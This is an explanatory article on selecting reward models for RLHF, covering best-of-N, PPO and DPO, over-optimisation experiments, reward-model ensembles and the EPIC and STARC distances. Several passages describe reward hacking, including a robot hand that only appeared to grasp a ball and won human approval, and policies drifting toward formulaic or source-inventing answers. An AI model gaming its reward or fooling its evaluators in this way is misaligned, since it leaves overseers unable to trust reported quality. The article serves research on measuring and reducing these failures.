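# Choosing reward models for RLHF by how well their scores predict downstream results

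## What a reward model does and why choosing one is hard

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score meant to reflect how much people would like that answer. Chatbot developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The method exists because much of what people want from an answer is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule. For example, most readers can say which of two poems they like better, but few could define a good poem in a form a computer could check. A reward model learns from a limited number of such comparisons to score any answer, and training then shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

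Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. During training, a reward model rather than a person scores the policy's answers, so a mistake in the scores can lead to a fault in the policy. A developer usually has several reward models to choose from, built on different base models or from different data, and wants to know which will produce the best policy. The only sure way to find out is to train a policy with each, which costs too much to do routinely.

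### From preference pairs to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes the recipe that became standard and the models it produced, called InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, a large language model, to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, each with a better (chosen) and a worse (rejected) answer, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The researchers trained the reward model on these pairs. The final stage used no human labels. The policy wrote answers to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

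The step from pairs to scores rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for the results of paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the strength as e^r, where r can be any number, positive or negative. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

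P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

To build a reward model, a developer takes a language model, replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjusts the whole so as to make the observed choices as probable as possible. That amounts to lowering, on average over all the pairs, the loss

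loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of the tides for a child, and the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.3. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is 0.77, so the model predicts a 77 per cent chance that a person would choose A. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.77, or 0.26, and training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.46, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction with a gradient more than three times as large.

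The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to both would change neither, which is why Ouyang and colleagues could shift all their scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. A score of 3 from one reward model is therefore not comparable to a 3 from another, so candidates can't be compared by how high their scores are. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of test items on which the reward model scores the better answer highest. It doesn't account for the size of the gap between scores, so a correct pair with a gap of 0.01 counts the same as one with a gap of 5, although the losses are 0.69 and 0.007. The formula is also a simplification, because it gives every answer a single strength, as if all labellers shared one scale of quality.

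### Best-of-N, PPO and DPO

Developers use a reward model in several ways, and these differ in how strongly they optimise the policy to exploit the model's weaknesses. A common measure of this optimisation is the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the optimised policy and its probability under the starting policy, then averages over answers that the optimised policy produces. The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

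Best-of-N sampling changes no weights. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores plays any part, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out, so doubling every score would leave the result as it was. The divergence has a well-known formula, here with n for the number of answers:

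KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

Each possible answer has a percentile u in the reward model's ranking, and for a single random answer u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws falls below u with probability u^n, so its density is n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

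For n = 16 the formula gives about 1.8 nats, and for n = 32 about 2.5, so a typical answer chosen by best-of-32 is about twelve times as likely under that procedure as in a single draw. Each doubling of n adds a little less than 0.7 nats, and a divergence of 10 nats would take about 60,000 answers per prompt. Best-of-N is therefore a fairly weak form of optimisation for any number of answers that a developer would sample.

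*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, not an equality as many papers had assumed. Its counterexample is a model with only two possible answers, each with probability one half. The divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, no matter how many answers one draws, while the formula grows without limit. The calculation above fails here because the percentiles are no longer evenly spread. For long answers, each of which is extremely improbable, the formula is close to exact if n is moderate.

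Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy itself. The policy writes a batch of answers, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect. PPO then raises the probability of words that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of words that led to less. To keep any single batch from changing the policy drastically, PPO stops adjusting a word's probability once the ratio of its new probability to its old one has moved past a narrow band around 1 in the desired direction. The updated policy then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of batches.

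The developer usually maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known solution to this problem. The ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of every answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to one. In the tides example, suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write A and B. A score gap of 1.2 then makes A eleven times as likely as B when β = 0.5, and about 160,000 times as likely when β = 0.1.

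PPO only approximates this solution, but the sum shows why it optimises the score so much harder than best-of-N does. The size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order, and only the penalty and the length of training limit how far the policy can move. As the policy moves, its answers become less like those in the preference pairs, and the reward model has not been trained on human judgements of such answers. Answers with undeservedly high scores become more frequent with each round. Past some point the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

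Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the scoring of fresh answers. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution just described around, so that the reward becomes a function of the policy: β times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and starting probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that trains the policy on preference pairs directly. With π for the policy in training and π₀ for the starting policy, it is

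loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] ).

DPO involves a separate reward model only when a developer uses one to decide which answer in each pair counts as chosen. The reward model can then mislabel pairs, but training never generates new answers that it might score far too high. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models are also used in online versions of such methods and to filter training data. In an online version, the policy writes new answers during training and the reward model labels them, which brings back some of the pressure toward answers that the reward model scores too high.

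### The selection problem

The decisive test of a reward model is whether the language model is good after RLHF, according to Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. To apply that test, a developer must train and evaluate a separate policy for each candidate reward model, which Frick, Li and colleagues call "prohibitively expensive and time-consuming".

Lambert quotes figures for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly documented model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers produced it by continuing a single reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. This is only a rough guide, because the run took its rewards from automatic correctness checks, not a reward model, and smaller policies need far less compute. But one run per reward model is hardly enough for a fair comparison. Lambert recommends trying ten learning rates on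 a new base model and repeating the best few settings with different random seeds, because the seed alone can meaningfully affect the result. Testing five reward models at three learning rates, with two seeds per rate, takes thirty runs.

Evaluations of the final policy are noisy too. When the Olmo 3 team evaluated the same models repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points on a version of AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, and 0.22 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A one-point difference between two policies on the chat test may therefore be due to chance.

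Developers instead run each candidate on a fixed set of prompts with existing, labeled answers, compute its accuracy or another statistic, and hope that this score ranks the candidates as full training runs would. To check whether it does, somebody has to do the full runs at least once, on a handful of reward models, and compare the two rankings, usually with a correlation coefficient. The table shows five invented reward models, their accuracy in per cent on two invented quick tests, and the win rate of the policy trained with each, which is how often people prefer its answers to those of a fixed rival.

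| Reward model | Accuracy, test 1 | Accuracy, test 2 | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| B | 65 | 65 | 45 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 49 |
| D | 75 | 80 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 56 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line. For each reward model, we multiply the accuracy's difference from the mean accuracy by the win rate's difference from the mean win rate, then add up these products. We divide the total by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. On test 1, the products add up to 235 and the squared differences to 250 and 262, so the coefficient is 235/√(250 × 262), or 0.92. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 means there is no linear relation, and −1 means the points lie exactly on a falling line.

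Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it ignores the size of the gaps. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6S/(m(m²−1)), where m is the number of reward models and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Test 1 ranks the models in the same order as the win rate, except that D and E are each off by one place. S is therefore 2, and the coefficient is 0.90.

Kendall correlation measures how consistently two rankings order pairs of candidates. Five reward models form ten pairs. Test 1 puts nine pairs in the same order as the win rate and one, D and E, in the opposite order. The coefficient is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80.

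Test 1 looks excellent by any of these measures, but a developer who trusts it picks E and gets a win rate of 56, when D would have given 60. Test 2 has much lower Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations (0.64, 0.60 and 0.40), but a developer who trusts it picks D. Test 2 puts A, B and C in exactly the wrong order. This lowers the coefficients, which take the whole list into account, but doesn't affect the developer's choice, which depends only on the top of the list.

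Including weak candidates also inflates a test's correlation. Without A and B, the correlations for test 1 fall to 0.63, 0.50 and 0.33. Poor reward models are easy to tell from good ones, so including them raises the coefficient, but the headline figure may be little help to a developer choosing among three good ones. With so few reward models, a high correlation can also arise by chance. Five reward models can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 5 of those have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 with the true order. A worthless test would therefore reach 0.90 about once in 24 attempts, and a researcher who tries two dozen statistics on the same five reward models could easily find one that appears to work.

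### What counts as a good result

The discussion so far has taken the last column of the table as given. But researchers measure the downstream outcome, the quality of the answers finally produced with a reward model's help, in several ways that may disagree. A quick test may predict one outcome well and another badly. Malik and colleagues therefore note that it is hard to compare tests by their correlations, because each correlation depends on which downstream tasks researchers chose.

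Human votes come closest to the purpose of RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers compare each model's answers with a baseline's and rate answers from 1 to 7. Frick and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. But votes are slow to collect, and they reflect an answer's style as well as its content. Lambert observes that average users often like longer answers, which can feel more thorough to someone judging quickly.

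When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, benchmark scores avoid that problem. They are cheap, and anyone can repeat them. But they do not cover tasks without an answer key, such as writing a short story. Among the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent to the early InstructGPT models, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent, while classification and question answering made up only about 18 per cent.

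For such prompts, many researchers use a judge model, which is a language model instructed to pick the better of two answers. Judge models are inexpensive and can be used on any subject, but they are biased. Lambert mentions two biases in GPT-4, one toward longer answers and one toward text that resembles its own. If a reward model has the same biases, the judge will rate the policy trained with it highly for qualities that people may not value, and the correlation between the reward model's test scores and downstream results will look stronger than it is.

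Gold reward is the true preference score, which nobody can observe directly. Experimenters usually substitute a stronger model's scores and treat them as the truth. They can then score every answer at every stage of training without paying labellers, and see exactly where the reward model's score diverges from the gold reward. However, the stronger model may also have faults, which the experiment cannot detect.

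## Measuring over-optimisation with a simulated human judge (2020–2023)

Early evidence of over-optimisation in language models came from a summarisation project at OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. To see how far they could optimise against a reward model, they took an early 1.3-billion-parameter version and trained several policies against it with PPO, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posters had written.

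Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the labellers' preference fell further below the reward model's prediction, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. At about 250 nats from the starting policy, nearly every summary followed the same formula. For example, a post about a broken fridge became "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", followed by a run of question marks and a plea for help. The policies used for the project's main results were 14 and 18 nats from the starting policy.

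Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-N, with up to 2,048 summaries per post, to compare reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference. The summaries selected by ROUGE peaked in quality sooner, and at a much lower level, than those selected by any of the reward models. They described this as a natural way to evaluate a metric, by optimising against it and seeing whether people like the result.

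The drawback was the number of human votes required. Each point on such a curve needs new votes, and the labellers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. Measuring a policy's win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 votes, and a full curve needs dozens of points for every reward model.

### A reward model in place of the labellers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labelling by replacing the labellers with a model. They used the scores of the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward. A policy wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and they always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. This produced 100,000 preference pairs, and they held back a tenth for testing.

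Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The labels recorded only the winner of each pair, not the gold scores. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored its answers with both that proxy and the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

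One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, the highest-scoring answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a confused answer about a pothole that both the proxy and the gold model scored well. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the pattern becomes smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

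### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold reward R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They took the root because KL behaves like a squared distance. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α sets how much gold reward each step away from the starting policy brings, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks.

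The peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (A chart caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. In both cases the slope falls steadily as d grows, so the point is a maximum.

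If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25 nats. A developer would need about 1,400 answers per prompt to reach it, by the usual formula for the divergence of best-of-N. The table gives other invented values, all with α = 1.

| Method | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
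| Best-of-N | 0.15 | 3.3 | 11 | 1.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.30 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |

Cutting β by a quarter moves the best-of-N peak to about 180,000 answers per prompt, far more than anyone would sample in a product. In reinforcement learning, the same cut multiplies the KL at the peak by five, because that KL depends exponentially on α/β. A developer who estimated β slightly wrong would therefore badly misjudge when to stop training.

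The best-of-N formula passed a stringent test. Gao and colleagues chose it using results for up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), and only then ran the experiment with 60,000 answers (about 10 nats). The curve fitted to the earlier data predicted the new results well. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. The researchers settled on it after trying several alternatives, and it cannot hold close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinite slope.

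Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to the policy's drift away from the kind of answers in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They point to drift because independent random noise in the proxy would not make the gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus such noise, both normally distributed, with a variance of 3 for the gold score and 1 for the noise. An answer that scored 2 points above average on the proxy would be expected to score 1.5 points above average on the gold score, since the gold score accounts for three-quarters of the proxy's variance. Optimisation would raise the gold score by less than the proxy score, but more of it would never do harm.

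### What changed the curves

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 pairs, larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so a larger proxy helped only by lowering β. Gao and colleagues could use these trends to predict the peak gold reward for a given proxy size.

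More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times left the gold reward unchanged, whereas training on four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. This suggests that developers may be able to test reward models on a small policy before training a large one, although the comparison covers only two policy sizes, both small by current standards.

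At any given KL, adding a KL penalty during PPO raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold reward. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings, and ran their other PPO experiments without the penalty.

PPO also moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-N for the same improvement. Its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while in best-of-N KL grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers, so a distance of 10 nats is not comparable between the two methods. The two curves looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead, although PPO reached the higher peak. With human judges, Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that best-of-N and PPO summaries with equal average reward were about equally good,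 even though the PPO policy had moved further.

The formula also suggests why developers gain from retraining the reward model on fresh labels as they go. Suppose they split a journey of length d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total is k times the reward for a distance of d/k, which comes to

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

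Using k stages instead of one adds βd log k to the gold reward. With β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four stages would add about 2.5 to a gold reward of 1.8. Gao and colleagues derived this gain from their formula but did not test it. The prediction must fail for large k, because each stage then covers a very short distance, where the formula does not hold.

### Validation loss as a predictor

These measurements require a gold model and many optimisation runs. Gao and colleagues also examined a predictor that takes less compute, the validation loss, which is the training loss computed on preference pairs held back from training. They hypothesised that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whether that loss was due to their size or their data. They compared each proxy's validation loss with the gold reward after best-of-1,000 and found "some weak evidence" for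 the hypothesis.

The loss on held-out pairs did reflect the effects of data just described. A proxy that guesses has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons brought it to 0.686, four passes over the same comparisons to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 comparisons to 0.655. Only training on 8,000 comparisons came with a clear gain in gold reward. But this was an easy test, because the proxies ranged from nearly useless to good and the gold model had labelled the held-out pairs without error.

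Validation loss no longer predicted robustness when the candidates were similar. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the experiment with openly available models and got curves of the same general shape. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and their gold model, trained on human preferences, 7 billion. They trained five copies of a proxy on identical data with different random seeds, which changed only the order of the data and the initial values of the layer that outputs the score. The validation losses of the five 44-million-parameter copies differed slightly, but the copy with the highest loss did not over-optimise under best-of-N, while others with lower losses did.

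Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found much the same with human labels. The Google team pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each version. For Reddit summaries, the 25 largest reward models had an average accuracy of 71.4 per cent on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their top scores to different summaries, out of 16, more than half the time. The summaries that one reward model scored highest also got much lower scores from the others, so part of each high score was specific to the model that gave it. Disagreement grew as RLHF moved the policy away from its starting point.

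Together, the three studies suggest that held-out loss or accuracy can distinguish a badly trained reward model from a well-trained one, but is of little use for choosing among candidates with nearly the same score.

### Combining several reward models

If equally accurate reward models make different mistakes, a developer may get better results by using several at once. Coste and colleagues combined their five copies into an ensemble and tried three ways of turning the five scores into one: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores.

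Suppose the five copies score one answer at 2.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and all score another at 0.6. The first answer has the higher mean, 0.7 to 0.6, because of a single high score that may well be a mistake. The second has the higher minimum, 0.6 to 0.3. The second also scores higher when the mean is reduced by a variance penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the first answer's variance of 0.43 lowers its score to 0.49, while the second stays at 0.6 because its scores don't vary.

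Coste and colleagues ran the comparison with clean labels, then with a quarter of the labels flipped at random to imitate disagreement among human labellers. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-12,500 sampling, the ensembles reached a final gold reward about 30 per cent above the average single proxy on clean labels and about 75 per cent above it on noisy ones. The paper's abstract gives the largest gain as 70 per cent. Ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty did not over-optimise in this range, but those that used the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

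A user would see a smaller difference than those percentages suggest. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the answer chosen by any of the three ensembles above the one chosen by a single proxy for about 58 per cent of prompts. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the figure rose to between 72 and 74 per cent for the ensembles using the mean or the variance penalty.

With PPO, taking the minimum score across the ensemble or penalising variance between its members reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single proxy required a coefficient twenty times as large, which considerably reduced the gold reward. The benefit of adding ensemble members levelled off at four or five, and ensembling gave gains beyond those from a larger proxy or more data.

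Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They used a larger reward model to judge best-of-N results on the Reddit summaries. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 87.3 per cent for an ensemble of five models that shared one pretraining run, and to 90 per cent for an ensemble from five separate pretraining runs. The best ensemble was also the most expensive, and few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times. Under RLHF, over-optimisation still occurred in many cases with ensembles that shared a pretraining run, and in a few cases with ensembles from separate runs.

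Some faults persisted in every ensemble because all the members made the same mistake, and no rule for combining scores can help when all of them are too high. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers in list format rose to about half, compared with 8 per cent in the human preference data. Summaries tuned for quality doubled in length and copied more from the post. Summaries tuned for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because vague summaries contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

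Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a formula. If J reward models have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their mean score is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

while their expected disagreement, measured as the variance among their scores, is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, provided that none of them is systematically more generous on a given prompt. For five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, the mean keeps 92 per cent of a single model's error variance, and the disagreement is only 8 per cent of it. The ensemble looks confident and is almost as easy to exploit as one model. Adding members hardly helps, because the error variance can't fall below ρσ².

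Later variants mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including a shared network with several scoring layers, ensembles that train only small add-on weights for each member, and a single reward model made by averaging the weights of several. These variants start from one pretrained model, so they don't address errors that come from pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues made this point about the add-on and averaging methods known in early 2024.

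### A gold model is not a person

The gold reward method can only detect errors that the proxy makes and the gold model does not. Gao and colleagues named this as their main limitation. In their experiment the gold labels are correct by definition, but real labels can differ from what people want. They mention an earlier project in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball, and the human judges approved. A gold model trained on such judgements would also give this behaviour a high score, so the chart would show steady progress.

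Coste and colleagues' label noise doesn't fill this gap, because they flipped labels at random. Random errors largely cancel out over many pairs, whereas human errors are often systematic. Reward models can also have systematic biases, such as one towards length. Stiennon and colleagues' largest reward model favoured an improved summary about two-thirds of the time when the improvement made it shorter, while people did so about three-quarters of the time. If the gold model has such a bias, the proxy will learn it from the labels, the policy will write longer answers, and both scores will rise.

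Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that a judge related to the reward model can understate over-optimisation. They evaluated the same policies with both a large T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data as the smaller reward models, and PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on those data. Over-optimisation after RLHF appeared greater when PaLM 2 was the judge. Gao and colleagues built their gold model and all their proxies on GPT-3, so the true decline in their experiments may have begun earlier than their curves indicate.

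Replacing the gold model with a stronger judge does not solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judge's errors, if independent of the ensemble's, are indistinguishable from an error that all the ensemble's members share. They propose telling the two apart with a pair of judges whose errors are unrelated, such as a held-out language model and a program that checks answers exactly, but no such program exists for a summary or a short story.

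## Scoring reward models without training a policy (2020–2024)

Gao and colleagues had to optimise a policy against each proxy before they could tell how good the proxy was. Other researchers tried to judge a reward model from its scores alone. Some, working on games and simulated robots, measured the distance between a learned reward function and the true one. In RLHF, researchers usually measured the reward model's accuracy on fixed preference pairs.

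### EPIC: a distance between reward functions

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argued that training a policy to test a reward function takes a lot of computation and is still unreliable. The policy may perform badly because the training algorithm failed, or perform well even though the reward function is wrong. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The trained agent goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, an agent with this reward goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

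Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) compares reward functions directly, without training a policy. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the agent's reward for moving from state s to state s′ by taking action a. The agent maximises the weighted sum of these rewards, where each step's weight is the previous step's multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

Two different reward functions can have the same best policy. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. Potential shaping does not change it either. This method gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over any endless path, the discounted added terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, which the agent does not choose.

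EPIC's first step removes the shaping. It replaces each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for every move out of s, but it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and subtracting that average cancels the change. The other terms do the same for s′ and for constant shifts.

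The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, this step also removes the effect of multiplying the rewards by a positive constant.

One example is a world with two states, home and goal, where γ = 0.5 and the agent earns 1 for every move that ends at the goal. The shaped version uses a potential of 2 at the goal and 0 at home.

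| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either one after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to home | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Home to goal | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Goal to home | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Goal to goal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average shaped reward is −1 for moves from the goal, 1 for moves from home and 0 overall, so the adjusted value of the move from home to goal is 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5. The two functions favour the same policy, but without the adjustment their correlation is 0.71 and their distance is 0.38. The adjustment reduces the distance to 0.

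Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a simulated maze in which the agent must go around a wall. Two reward functions, one learned from reward labels and one from preferences, had EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward, using samples from random movement. Policies trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. Two others, learned from demonstrations, had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies scored −27 and −31. EPIC separated the two good reward functions from the two bad ones, but this was not a hard test because there were only four candidates and the gap between the pairs was wide.

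### What the regret bounds promise

Policy regret is the quality lost by optimising for the learned reward instead of the true one. Gleave and colleagues proved that, for the best policies under each reward, it is at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward, and K describes how well the sample covers the policies' behaviour. No move may be more than K times as likely under either policy, at any time step, as it is in the sample.

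The bound is loose. If every true reward is +1 or −1 and γ = 0.99, total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100, so no policy can fall more than 200 short of the best one. The bound drops below 200 only if the EPIC distance is under 0.125 even when K = 1, and under 0.00125 when K = 100.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) objected to the scale on which EPIC measures regret. A reward function can have large values that barely affect which policy is better, so regret that is small relative to ‖R‖ may still be most of the gap between the best and worst policies. They measured regret as a share of that gap and proved that, on this scale, a small EPIC distance guarantees nothing about regret.

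Their own family of distances, standardised reward comparison (STARC), removes one more irrelevant difference. If an action leads to either of two states with equal chance, a reward of 1 in both gives the same expected reward as 2 in one and 0 in the other. STARC treats these as identical, then rescales the two reward functions being compared to the same size and measures how far apart they are. The distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, which is how much worse a policy can be than an alternative that the learned reward ranks below it. That regret is therefore small when the distance is small and large when the distance is large.

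Calculating the lower limit requires knowing the environment, or at least being able to sample from it. If actions have no effect, all policies are equally good and regret is zero however wrong the reward function is. EPIC can't account for this because it excludes, by design, how the environment responds to actions.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. A STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. In a larger simulation with continuous movement, sampling error made the absolute distances unreliable. The estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the reward functions in the expected order.

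EPIC and STARC both require the true reward function as an input, which is unavailable in RLHF. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) could use EPIC on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a description, because its tasks had defined goals. Gleave and colleagues suggested training a stand-in for the true reward on a large set of human data. A candidate's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward. For human preferences, that last distance is unknown, a problem that also limits experiments with a gold model.

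### Low error, high regret

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward function, "Mirage", to make their own method fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Its distance from the true reward, measured on random movement, was 0.017, smaller than that of any learned function, yet a policy trained on it scored −30. The distance rose to 0.40 only when the sample mixed random moves with an expert's, because the resulting paths often went around the wall and then wandered.

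The same thing can happen with answers to a prompt. Suppose a policy gives a correct answer 60 per cent of the time, an incomplete one 39.9 per cent and one with an invented source 0.1 per cent, with gold rewards of 1, 0 and −1. A reward model gives the first two kinds their gold rewards but scores the third 2. Its average error on the policy's answers is 0.003, and it correctly ranks 99.6 per cent of pairs containing two different kinds of answer. The results of optimising against this reward model can be calculated from the formulas for best-of-N and for the ideal policy under a KL penalty β.

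| Use of the reward model | Answers with an invented source | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.60 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.6% | 0.97 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | −0.26 |
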